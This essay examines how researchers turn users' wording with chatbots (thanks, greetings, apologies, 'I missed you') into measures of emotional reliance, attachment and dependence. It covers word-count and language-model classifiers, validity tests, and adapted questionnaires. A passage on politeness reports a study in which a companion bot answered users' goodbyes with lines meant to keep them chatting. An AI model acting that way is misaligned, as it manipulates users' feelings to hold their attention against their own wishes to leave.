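# Reading emotional reliance on AI from how users phrase their messages

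## What counts as emotional reliance, and what makes a measure valid?

Emotional reliance on AI is the habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort, support or help managing feelings. Researchers and AI companies want to know how common it is and when it causes problems, and their most plentiful evidence is the text users type. People give their assistants names, wish them good morning, thank them, apologise to them and write "I missed you" after a week away. A marker is a feature of wording that a researcher counts as a sign of a psychological state. Its validity is the degree to which scores based on it reflect that state.

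Two invented users, Ruth and Owen, both end a conversation with "thank you, you're the best". The assistant has just fixed a formula in Ruth's spreadsheet. Owen talks to the assistant every night, at the hour when he used to call his friends. Their words could express any of several things that writing on the subject often treats as the same.

### What the same five words can mean

Ruth's message is most likely politeness, carried over from how people talk to each other. Researchers differ on whether to count this as emotional reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a codebook for conversations with Replika and Character.AI, two apps for ongoing companionship. Its code for treating the AI as a companion excludes casual politeness and obvious role-play. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which rates conversations with Anthropic's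 assistant Claude, likewise puts "Thanks for walking me through this" at zero on its attachment scale. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses broader criteria. One of its questions is whether a message contains "affectionate or appreciative language", a description that would fit both Ruth's thanks and Owen's.

Anthropomorphism means crediting a machine with human motives, feelings or character. It is hard to isolate even in a definition. Phang and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "You always know how to make me feel better", which equally describes using the chatbot for comfort. Yet a person can find a chatbot uncannily human without ever confiding in it.

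Attachment has an older and stricter meaning. John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst, used the word for the system that keeps an infant close to whoever protects it, and his colleague Mary Ainsworth later distinguished attachments from the broader class of affectional bonds. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets out her criteria. An affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally, and is with one particular figure whom no other can replace. The person wants to stay near that figure or in touch with it, and is distressed by unwilling separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also goes to the figure for comfort when something is wrong (a safe haven) and draws enough security from it to explore (a secure base). By these criteria, hours of use don't establish a bond. Owen may have one with his assistant,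 but not if he would be just as content with a rival company's chatbot.

Few people who study AI hold to the full list, so two studies that both report "attachment" may have measured different things. Some researchers reviewed in *Human-AI attachment* call an attachment robust when a person seeks out the AI while upset, suffers on separation and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. A common looser meaning is a lasting emotional bond with a particular assistant or character, shown, for instance, by distress at its loss. Ainsworth would have called that an affectional bond. Sharma and colleagues' attachment scale instead measures how far a user's self-worth and identity have become bound up with the AI.

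Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as how far users turn to an AI for support and for managing their emotions, and they do not treat it as harmful in itself. Under this definition, users can rely on an AI emotionally without feeling a bond with it. Owen fits the definition whatever he believes about the assistant, since he could think of it as a clever autocomplete and still go to it every night to calm down.

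The troubling form is emotional overreliance, which is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Nguyen and colleagues define it by these qualities rather than by amount because comfort has no clear threshold for overreliance. Research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear one: the AI's answer was wrong and the user accepted it anyway. For comfort, someone would have to decide how much from a machine is too much. Owen's nightly talks in place of calls to friends suggest exclusivity, though a man whose friends have moved to another time zone is in a different position from one who has stopped answering them. Nguyen and colleagues code harm separately because overreliance describes how a person uses the AI, not what results from that use.

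Dependence is difficulty doing without the assistant, with signs such as loss of control, withdrawal or conflict with the rest of life. Sharma and colleagues build their scale around the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" An account of panicking during an outage counts as evidence, but long conversations, frequent sessions, intimate confessions and calling the AI "buddy" do not. Questionnaires, the usual yardstick, include similar items, such as one quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Dependence can also have little to do with comfort. In one example Sharma and colleagues wrote for their scale, a student revising for medical exams has begun to feel odd studying without the AI and worries because it will not be there on exam day. By that standard, Ruth might be more dependent than Owen if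 she can no longer face a spreadsheet alone.

### Attachment style is a trait

Attachment style is a person's general way of relating to people they are close to. Psychologists usually score it on two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance, according to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*. People high in attachment anxiety worry about whether a partner is available and attentive, while people high in avoidance prefer not to rely on others or open up to them. Most researchers treat both as matters of degree, so a secure person is someone who scores low on both.

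An attachment style belongs to a person and carries over, at least partly, between relationships, whereas an attachment to an AI, if it exists, is between one person and one assistant. Someone can have a highly anxious style and feel nothing for any chatbot. The terms are easy to confuse because researchers have also begun to score anxiety and avoidance towards the AI itself. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes work in which anxiety towards an AI means a need for reassurance and a fear of inadequate responses, and avoidance means discomfort with closeness.

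A user who writes "sorry, did I say something wrong?" to a chatbot may have formed a bond with it, or may write that to everybody. A reader cannot tell which from the chatbot transcript alone.

### Two ways of turning wording into numbers

The older method is to count words that match a dictionary. Its best-known tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with more than 100 built-in lists of words, word stems and emoticons, each representing a psychological category such as anger or affiliation. The program checks every word of a text against the lists and reports the matches for each list as a percentage of all words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words and 10 affiliation words scores 5.0% and 1.0% in those categories.

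The method needs few resources, is transparent, and gives the same result every time. But it ignores context, so it counts "mad" as anger even when somebody is mad about a new boyfriend. LIWC's developers reply that a happy writer will normally use several other happy words too, so the error averages out over a long text. Chat messages, however, are often short. In "thank you, you're the best", a single match puts the score at 20%, four times the figure for the speech, and the developers advise some scepticism about anything under 25 to 50 words. Pooling a user's messages solves the length problem, but the method still ignores context, so a user who pastes in a love letter for proofreading will look affectionate.

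The newer method uses a language model as a classifier, a program that labels text, by asking it a question about each message. Phang and colleagues give the model a snippet of conversation and ask it to judge the last message "yes", "no" or "unsure", using the earlier messages as context. Their instructions tell the model to ignore fiction that the user is writing and let it answer "no" when a message is too short to judge. Nguyen and colleagues give the model up to five messages on either side of the target and run a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 14 behaviours. Sharma and colleagues ask for a grade from none to severe and tell the model to rely on what the user explicitly wrote, without inferring anything from politeness, enthusiasm or heavy use.

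A language model can usually tell a request for a love letter from a declaration of love, but the measure then depends on how the prompt is worded. Adding "or appreciative" to a question about affection changes which people are classified as affectionate. Changing the underlying model may also change the answers, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge of their own classifiers.

The steps before the question also affect the score. Phang and colleagues first screen each conversation with five broad classifiers, for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. They ask a detailed question only about conversations that pass at least one related screen, and record "no" for the rest. Ruth's spreadsheet session would probably fail the screen, while Owen's evening talk would pass. Their scores for affectionate language would then differ because of the rest of each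 conversation, not because of the thanks.

### Messages, conversations and users

A researcher also has to choose whether to count messages or users. Suppose ten users send 100 messages each, and one of them writes 50 affectionate messages while the others write none. Then 5% of messages are affectionate, but 10% of users sent at least one affectionate message. Both figures are correct, and either could appear in a headline.

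Phang and colleagues generally mark a conversation as positive if any message in it is positive, which introduces a bias. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in a conversation of 10 messages and about 63% in one of 100. Long conversations therefore look more emotional than short ones even when nothing emotional happens in them, and the people who have long conversations are the people a study of reliance is about.

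Phang and colleagues offer a correction. Suppose a conversation has N messages, of which m are positive, and a standard conversation has K. The adjusted score is the chance that K messages, drawn at random from the N, include at least one positive:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K set at 10, a conversation with one positive message out of 100 scores 0.1, while the simple rule would give it 1. The simple rule still applies to conversations with fewer than K messages.

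Phang and colleagues score each user by the share of that user's conversations that are positive. The score therefore depends on how people divide their messages into conversations. Someone who keeps one thread open for months has had only one conversation, so their score is either zero or 100%.

A deeper problem is that reliance, attachment and dependence are facts about a person over time, while a message records only one moment. A single sentence cannot show persistence, the first of Ainsworth's criteria, unless the user reports it. Privacy rules limit Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they can learn what happens when the AI is unavailable only from users who mention it.

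### The tests a marker has to pass

"I missed you" looks like a sign of attachment, so it has face validity, which *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) defines as the degree to which a test seems, from its content and format, to measure its target. Face validity is a good enough reason to try a marker, but not to trust it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) divides validity proper into convergent, discriminant and criterion validity, and treats reliability as a requirement for all three.

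A marker is reliable if it gives the same result each time it is applied to the same message, as when two coders working separately both label Owen's message as affectionate. Percentage agreement makes rare markers look more reliable than they are. If 10 messages in 1,000 express distress at losing the AI, a coder who always answers "no" will agree with an accurate coder 99% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example, alpha is about zero.

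A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, users who often write "I missed you" should also score high on a questionnaire about their bond with the assistant. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not agree with measures of things it should be distinct from, so a marker of attachment must not merely track loneliness, depression, talkativeness or hours of use. A raw count of thank-yous fails this test because someone who sends 300 messages has more occasions to say thanks than someone who sends three. Discriminant validity is harder to show than convergent validity when a measure is based on language, since lonely people may both talk more and rely more.

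A marker has criterion validity if it predicts something outside the text, such as how upset users are when a company retires the model they talk to, or whether they see less of their friends six months later. Finally, the marker must mean the same thing across groups and languages. In parts of northern England, people say "thanks, love" to bus drivers, and a classifier trained on speakers from elsewhere could mistake this politeness for affection. Phang and colleagues analyse only conversations in English, which avoids differences between languages but not differences among English speakers.

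### Precision and recall

Classifiers bring two more numbers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are emotionally reliant on an assistant, and that a classifier flags 120 people:

| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.73 here. Overall accuracy is much higher, at 94%, mainly because most users are not reliant and the classifier does not flag most of them. Precision falls as the condition becomes rarer, which matters a great deal for safety monitoring.

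All of this assumes that somebody knows who is really reliant. In practice, the "real" cases are usually messages that human coders gave the label after reading the transcript, so precision and recall measure how well the program's labels match the coders' labels. A classifier for appreciative language that flagged both Ruth and Owen would have made no mistakes, but it would be wrong about Ruth if it were used to measure emotional reliance.

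## How do questionnaires measure bonds with AI?

Human coders cannot tell whether Owen has a bond with his assistant because they know only what he typed, so somebody has to ask him. Researchers usually do this with a questionnaire, a list of statements such as "I share details about my private life with it" that respondents rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Adding up the ratings gives a score that researchers can use to check a marker.

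Questionnaires need checking too, because their designers have usually borrowed from research on broadcast audiences, romantic partners or addiction, and the source affects what a high score means.

### Bonds with people on the air

In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television hosts talk to strangers as if they were friends. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a woman spoke tenderly to lonely men. A regular listener could come to feel that he knew her, though she didn't know he existed. They called these one-sided bonds para-social, and thought them harmless for most people and pathological only when they replaced ordinary social life in defiance of the facts.

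In 1985, Rubin, Perse and Powell turned the idea into a questionnaire, the Parasocial Interaction Scale. It has 20 statements about a viewer's favourite newscaster, such as that the newscaster is like an old friend, or that the viewer misses him or her when the newscaster is on holiday. In their study, lonelier viewers did not score higher on the scale.

Much of the Parasocial Interaction Scale, despite its name, concerns feelings that continue when the television is off. Hartmann and Goldhoorn (2011) therefore separated parasocial interaction, the sense during a broadcast that presenter and viewer are aware of each other, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts between broadcasts. Their own scale covers only the interaction, asking viewers, for example, how strongly they felt that the presenter knew they were there and reacted to what they said or did. The same distinction applies to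 chat. "You really get me", typed in the middle of a conversation, may express a feeling of the moment, while "I missed you" refers to the time between conversations.

These questions don't work as intended for chatbots, because chatbots do react to what the user says. Agreeing with such a statement revealed an illusion in television viewers, but the statement is true for anyone with a working chatbot, including Ruth. Chatbots can also seem to know the user. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) describes how a general-purpose assistant can acquire a familiar identity through repeated exchanges, a consistent persona and apparent memory of earlier conversations.

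Researchers disagree about whether bonds with AI are reciprocal. A Harvard summary of Julian De Freitas's research on AI companions describes conversational AI as offering "active reciprocity", unlike the one-way bond with a celebrity. It also reports that Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes more cautious work, in which AI may reproduce some functions of close relationships without reciprocity, mutual obligation or sacrifice. The two views partly use "reciprocity" in different senses, since an assistant can reply to a user every night without ever needing the user's help. A questionnaire can record only how the relationship feels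 to the user.

### Six signs of addiction

Several AI scales draw on the components model of behavioural addiction, which the British psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005 to cover activities, such as gambling, that involve no drug. It has six components:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to feel better or to escape.
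- **Tolerance:** the same effect takes more and more of it.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping brings on distress.
- **Conflict:** it clashes with relationships, work or the person's own wishes.
- **Relapse:** the old pattern returns after an attempt to stop.

Owen already shows mood modification if he opens the chatbot to calm down. He would also show tolerance if calming down used to take ten minutes and now takes two hours.

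Researchers found all six components in 318 Reddit posts by teenagers about chatbots, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. The posts are good evidence that some young users have experiences that fit the model, but they can't show how common these experiences are, because teenagers who are happy with their chatbots have less reason to post about quitting.

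The definitions of these criteria also change when applied to chatbots. Neuroscience News describes salience as a deepening emotional attachment to bots in place of people. Under this description, growing fonder of a bot at the expense of friends is itself a sign of addiction, whereas a gambler can meet Griffiths's criterion without being emotionally attached to the game. Mood modification has a similar problem because its definition is close to that of emotional reliance, which is not harmful in itself.

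The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024, has 11 statements, each rated on a four-point scale. The statements draw on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which lists that disorder only as a condition for further study. Versions reworded for chatbots in general include statements about lingering thoughts of chatbots, loss of interest in earlier pleasures, lost sleep, and hiding the extent of use from family, friends or therapists.

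Someone could agree with any of these statements without having a bond with the chatbot. A student who stays up until four generating essays could score high while seeing the chatbot only as a tool. The evidence for the scale is also at an early stage, and its developers called their validation a preliminary report.

### Scales about relationships

Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published the nine-statement Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) in 2022 to measure emotional dependence on another person, typically a romantic partner. Researchers adapt it by putting a chatbot in the partner's place, as Fang and colleagues did in a 2025 trial of ChatGPT. One adapted statement is "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". Most people know what it is like when a partner grows distant, but a chatbot could seem distant because of an outage, a refusal or a cooler tone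 after an update, and respondents have to guess which one the statement means. Evidence that the original scale works for couples does not show that the adapted version works for chatbots.

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote new statements for *LLM-D12* because they doubted that symptoms of addiction capture what people do with language models. They regard dependency as a level of reliance that may become a problem in some circumstances but does not necessarily indicate one. They drafted 26 statements and kept 12, which respondents rate from 1 to 6. Six form an Instrumental Dependency scale, with statements such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and six form a Relationship Dependency scale, with statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Ruth could score high on the first scale and low on the second, which a single total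 would hide.

Yankouskaya and colleagues recruited 526 British adults, with an average age of about 28, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, on one random half of the sample and tested the result on the other half. Two groups of statements fitted the second half far better than one. The two groups have a correlation of about 0.71, so people who rely on an AI model for decisions also tend to treat it as company.

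Yankouskaya and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for the relationship half and 0.84 for the instrumental half. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements in a group. In its standardised form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between them, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For six statements, an alpha of 0.91 means the average correlation between them is about 0.63. That is high, but asking nearly the same thing twice can raise alpha. The two statements most closely tied to the relationship scale both begin "It helps me feel less alone". Alpha is therefore good evidence that people answered consistently, but only weak evidence that they have a bond.

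There is less evidence from outside the scale. Yankouskaya and colleagues compared scores with measures of internet addiction, attitudes to AI, trust in the model and enjoyment of hard thinking. Together, these measures explained 36% of the variation in instrumental scores and 20% in relationship scores. None of them measures closeness, loneliness or grief, and all the data came from a single survey. The comparison supports the idea that the two halves of the scale behave differently, but it doesn't show whether someone with a high relationship score would miss the assistant.

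Another weakness is that the final questionnaire has only one reversed statement, meaning one that a dependent person should disagree with. Designers often include such statements to catch respondents who agree with everything. Yankouskaya and colleagues drafted eight but had to drop seven because the answers did not rise steadily with the rest of the scale. The remaining one is about using the model "solely as a tool". People who tend to agree with whatever they read could therefore look somewhat dependent on both halves of the questionnaire.

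Translations have mostly supported the scale's division into two groups of statements. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model dependency scale* confirmed it among 402 German-speaking users. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) also found both groups, but some relationship statements were more strongly related to the scale in one language than in another. It concludes that relational dependency is a broad tendency to experience the model as socially responsive and is not defined by particular expressions of closeness. If so, a fixed list of affectionate phrases is a poor way to detect it, especially across languages.

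*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) warns that the scale does not diagnose addiction, since it does not require relapse or a total loss of control.

Yang and Oshio's Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (2025), developed in two pilot studies and a main survey, measures anxiety and avoidance towards an AI. Both scores are easiest to interpret when the person already has some kind of relationship with the AI. Someone who uses an AI spreadsheet assistant would probably prefer emotional distance from it, but calling them avoidant would suggest a strained bond where there may be none. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because a user who feels secure with a chatbot and one who has never thought about the matter could both report little anxiety.

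Kasturiratna and Hartanto's AI Attachment Scale (2026) measures the bond more directly. Lakhan reports that they developed its 15 statements in five studies with 1,259 people, and that it separates emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respectful or moral regard for AI. Overall attachment was associated with social anxiety, but also with positive mood and satisfaction with life. Loneliness was associated only with replacing human contact, so attached users are not necessarily lonely, as Rubin, Perse and Powell's newscaster study had already suggested. Moral regard matters when interpreting markers of attachment in messages because someone can apologise to a chatbot out of principle without feeling close to it.

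Because there are so many scales, two studies of "AI dependence" may measure largely different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds faults in both main approaches. Scales based on addiction symptoms may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, which means relying on a tool to get things done. Those based on strong attachment may not include any signs of dependence.

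### Young adults who call themselves dependent

A simple test of these scales is to ask people whether they are dependent and see whether their scores agree. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* did this in the summer of 2025 with 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week and were recruited through Prolific or a newsletter for interns. Participants described AI dependence in their own words, said how dependent they felt, and rated statements from existing measures, including adapted versions of ADS-9 and the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent.

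On average, those 74 disagreed with the statements that were supposed to detect dependence:

| Statement | Scale maximum | Median, dependent (74) | Median, others (216) | Correlation with feeling dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Relies too much on chatbots | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Feels uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 |
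| Always needs them to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Is emotionally dependent on them | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |

The correlations between the scales and the self-descriptions are moderate and all positive, so people who felt more dependent tended to give higher ratings. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that the two are misaligned. However, people who call themselves dependent often gave ratings that fell short of agreement, so a researcher who counted only those who agreed that they rely too much on chatbots would miss at least half of them.

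The strongest correlation in the study was with how often people used chatbots, at 0.53. The correlation with typical session length was only 0.17. So someone who asks a chatbot twenty quick questions a day may feel more dependent than someone who talks to one for a whole evening.

Much of the gap comes from what participants meant by dependence. They described constant use, saving effort and handing over their thinking, and one had "completely depended" on AI to pass a maths class. The questionnaire also included a reminder that dependence can be harmless, with the example of needing glasses to see. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for reasons related to companionship, so most of the group resemble Ruth more than Owen. One participant, though, did feel a need to talk to a chatbot to recover from a strong emotion such as anxiety. The study is a good reason not to use emotional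 or clinical scales to measure everyday dependence on AI. It is much weaker evidence about how those scales perform among people in love with a Replika character, because hardly any such people took part.

### Is it attachment, and is it addiction?

A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies challenges the concepts of chatbot attachment and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. But they conclude that the 12 studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and they place users' involvement on a wide spectrum. A narrative review like this one evaluates selected studies through argument and does not pool their data. It can show that the existing evidence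 is inadequate, but not that no chatbot user is attached or addicted.

Researchers who speak of attachment point to how users react when a companion changes. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. According to Lakhan, the research, by De Freitas and colleagues, drew on 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. It covered Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which some users felt had made their companion colder. People described sadness and the loss of a friend or partner, and some tried to get the earlier version back.

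This is strong evidence for part of Ainsworth's list. These users were distressed by a separation they had not chosen, and a newer model was no substitute. *Human-AI attachment* likewise concludes that some AI applications evoke attachment behaviours similar to those between people. But Ainsworth also required a secure base, and Lakhan describes the evidence for one as tentative. By Ainsworth's criteria, the grief shows that some users had an affectional bond but doesn't prove full attachment. Researchers who define attachment more loosely, as a lasting bond with distress at its loss, already have enough evidence of it.

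The dispute over addiction is about whether chatbot use impairs people's lives. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction, and critics who share their doubts see too little evidence of such harm. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, defend an addiction framework, citing emerging clinical observations of intensive use by vulnerable people. Others add that an unrecognised problem goes untreated. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive* cites an experimental study in which young adults in Bogotá found AI tools more rewarding than money under certain conditions. That shows the tools are attractive, but it doesn't establish impairment.

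In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) takes a middle position, reviewing problematic use without treating it as an established diagnosis. This seems the most defensible reading for now. Some users plainly struggle to stop, but diagnosing a separate disorder would require evidence that the chatbot causes their trouble, rather than something else such as depression.

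Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defined AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. On a scale that follows this definition, attached people will score as more addicted regardless of how the attachment affects their lives. Lakhan proposes measuring three things separately: the strength of the attachment, the user's ability to pause or adapt, and the consequences for sleep, duties and relationships. On this view, heavy use, romantic language and a named persona are not enough to show a problem. Someone could name his assistant and love it, and still be fine if he can put it away when a friend calls.

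### From statements to messages

Self-report is also an imperfect measure. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may have been embarrassed to report this use or unaware of it. The researchers may also have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship, in which case the questionnaire was more accurate. It is unclear from the two percentages alone which measure was wrong.

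Comparing scale statements with messages that might express them shows what linguistic markers might be able to detect. Feelings towards the assistant are the easiest to express in a message to it. Effects on the rest of the user's life are harder to detect because the user has to mention them, and someone who hides the habit from family may not discuss it with the chatbot either. The statements below are shortened, and the messages are invented.

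| Statement | Scale | Message that might express it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the figure during an absence | Parasocial Interaction Scale | "I missed you this week" | May be a conventional greeting |
| Treats it as a genuine companion | LLM-D12, relationship | "Night! Talk tomorrow" | May be politeness |
| Feels less alone and less need to talk to others | LLM-D12, relationship | "I'd rather tell you than my sister" | May apply to one awkward subject |
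| Feels uneasy deciding without it | LLM-D12, instrumental | "Just checking with you before I say yes" | May be sensible caution |
| Could not bear to lose access | ADS-9, adapted | "Please don't let them shut you down" | May be a joke or role-play |
| Needs reassurance from the AI | Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | "Are you annoyed with me?" | The user may write this to everybody |
| Has moral regard for AI | AI Attachment Scale | "Sorry I snapped at you" | Requires no closeness |
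| Turns to it to relieve anxiety | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | "I'm panicking, talk to me" | One bad night is not a pattern |
| Loses sleep | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | None, unless the user mentions it | Late timestamps may belong to a night worker |
| Hides use from family or friends | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | None, unless the user confesses | Silence looks the same as having nothing to hide |
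| Has lost interest in earlier pleasures | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | None, unless the user mentions it | May be a symptom of depression |

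## What do names, greetings, apologies and relational verbs show?

Most of the invented messages in the table above have an ordinary explanation, usually manners. People say please, thank you and goodbye to strangers they will never see again. If they do the same with software, a researcher who counts these words as signs of a bond will find bonds that don't exist. So it helps to know how much social language people use with software they feel nothing for.

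### Manners without a bond

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without believing that the computers are human. In a 1999 experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated its teaching. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more kindly than those who used a different computer or a paper form, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Nass and Moon (2000) called this kind of behaviour mindless. People know that a computer has no feelings, but words and turn-taking are enough to trigger their social habits.

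Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with desktop computers, did not find the effect, and suggested that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and far better at conversation, so this result doesn't settle whether people treat them socially.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) offers a closer test. In the study, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye chosen from a short list. Jessie answered most participants with a line meant to make them stay. The researchers then read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, and 42.8% of these participants were polite. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Another offered to talk again later that evening after Jessie metaphorically grabbed them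 by the arm.

Fifteen minutes is too short to form an attachment by any definition in use, so this warmth must come from something else, most obviously manners. Some of the courtesy may have been meant for the researchers, who were paying for the conversation. Not everyone was courteous, and one participant told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol".

Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, reached a similar view of courtesy by watching professionals and students work with ChatGPT. Gibbons, in *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI*, sorts what they did into four overlapping degrees:

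| Degree | What the user does | Emotional connection | Practical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | Says please, thank you, hello or goodbye | Low | Low |
| Reinforcement | Praises good answers or scolds bad ones | Low | Medium |
| Roleplay | Asks the chatbot to act as, say, a project manager | Medium | High |
| Companionship | Relies on the chatbot as an emotional being | High | High |

Some of the participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. One man who greeted the chatbot and said goodbye to it could not say why. A woman who wrote "Pretty good job!" wanted the system to register what she liked so that it would do the same again.

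The ranking is a judgement by experienced observers. The participants did not fill in a questionnaire about their feelings, and the description of companionship draws on other researchers' work with a Replika forum. Still, the ranking fits the experiment with Jessie. Courtesy is weak evidence of a bond, but it isn't evidence against one, since people who love a chatbot presumably thank it too.

### Please and thank you

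Thanking somebody usually implies that they meant well or made an effort. A user who thanks an assistant may therefore be crediting it with good intentions, which is a step towards a relationship with it.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, all from two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model labelled the user's tone in each. It labelled only 5.6% of conversations polite, a category that covered "please", "thank you", hedging and appreciation. It labelled 81.5% blunt, meaning bare requests with no softening, 11.6% neutral, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential.

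These labels need some caution because the sample used to check them was small and was also used to correct the instructions. For each of their measures, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations, found 56% agreement at first, and rewrote the instructions until agreement on those ten reached 100%. Even so, the labels would have to be very wrong for politeness to be common.

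Survey respondents report more politeness to AI than the logs show. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey in which 67% of American respondents said they were always polite to AI. The survey and the logs cover different people, and someone who says please once in a long conversation may consider themselves polite even if the model doesn't classify them that way. Even so, a gap this large suggests that people overstate their politeness, and that asking them about it is no substitute for counting it in their messages.

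The survey is more helpful about motives. Of the people who said they were always polite, 82% said it was simply the nice thing to do. The other 18% were polite out of caution, in case AI ever rises up against humanity, rather than out of affection.

Other users are polite because they hope for better answers. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* told readers there was a legitimate reason for courtesy, citing research from Waseda University and the RIKEN institute in Japan. A later review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit and that the best level varies with language and culture. This disagreement hardly matters for interpreting a message, because someone who has read that "please" works may type it for that reason alone.

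Politeness also seems to be declining. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The share of requests with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Purely social prompts, such as a greeting or a word of thanks, fell from 23 to 16, but these counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. Šekrst and Karlić attribute the remaining politeness to habits carried over from human conversation.

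Heyselaar's suggestion about new technology would predict this decline, but a change in who was using ChatGPT could also explain it. ChatGPT had many more users in 2025, and the newcomers may have been less polite from the start. We can't tell from the prompts whether any particular person stopped saying please.

In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied about 295,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a free website where people could try different language models. Users wrote "please" more often in their second message than in their first, then less often after that. They used "you" more as conversations went on. Thanks typically came in the last message. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people first treat the model as a machine, then start behaving as they would with a person once they read a fluent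 reply.

Part of this rise may come from how Schneider and colleagues calculate it. They divide the number of polite words in a message by its length, and users' messages get shorter after the first, so one "please" makes up 2.5% of a 40-word request but 10% of a 10-word follow-up. A second message can also refer to the AI's previous reply, and "you missed row seven" contains "you" without being friendly. The later fall in "please" is harder to explain this way, so the conjecture may be partly right, but Schneider and colleagues say it needs testing in a laboratory.

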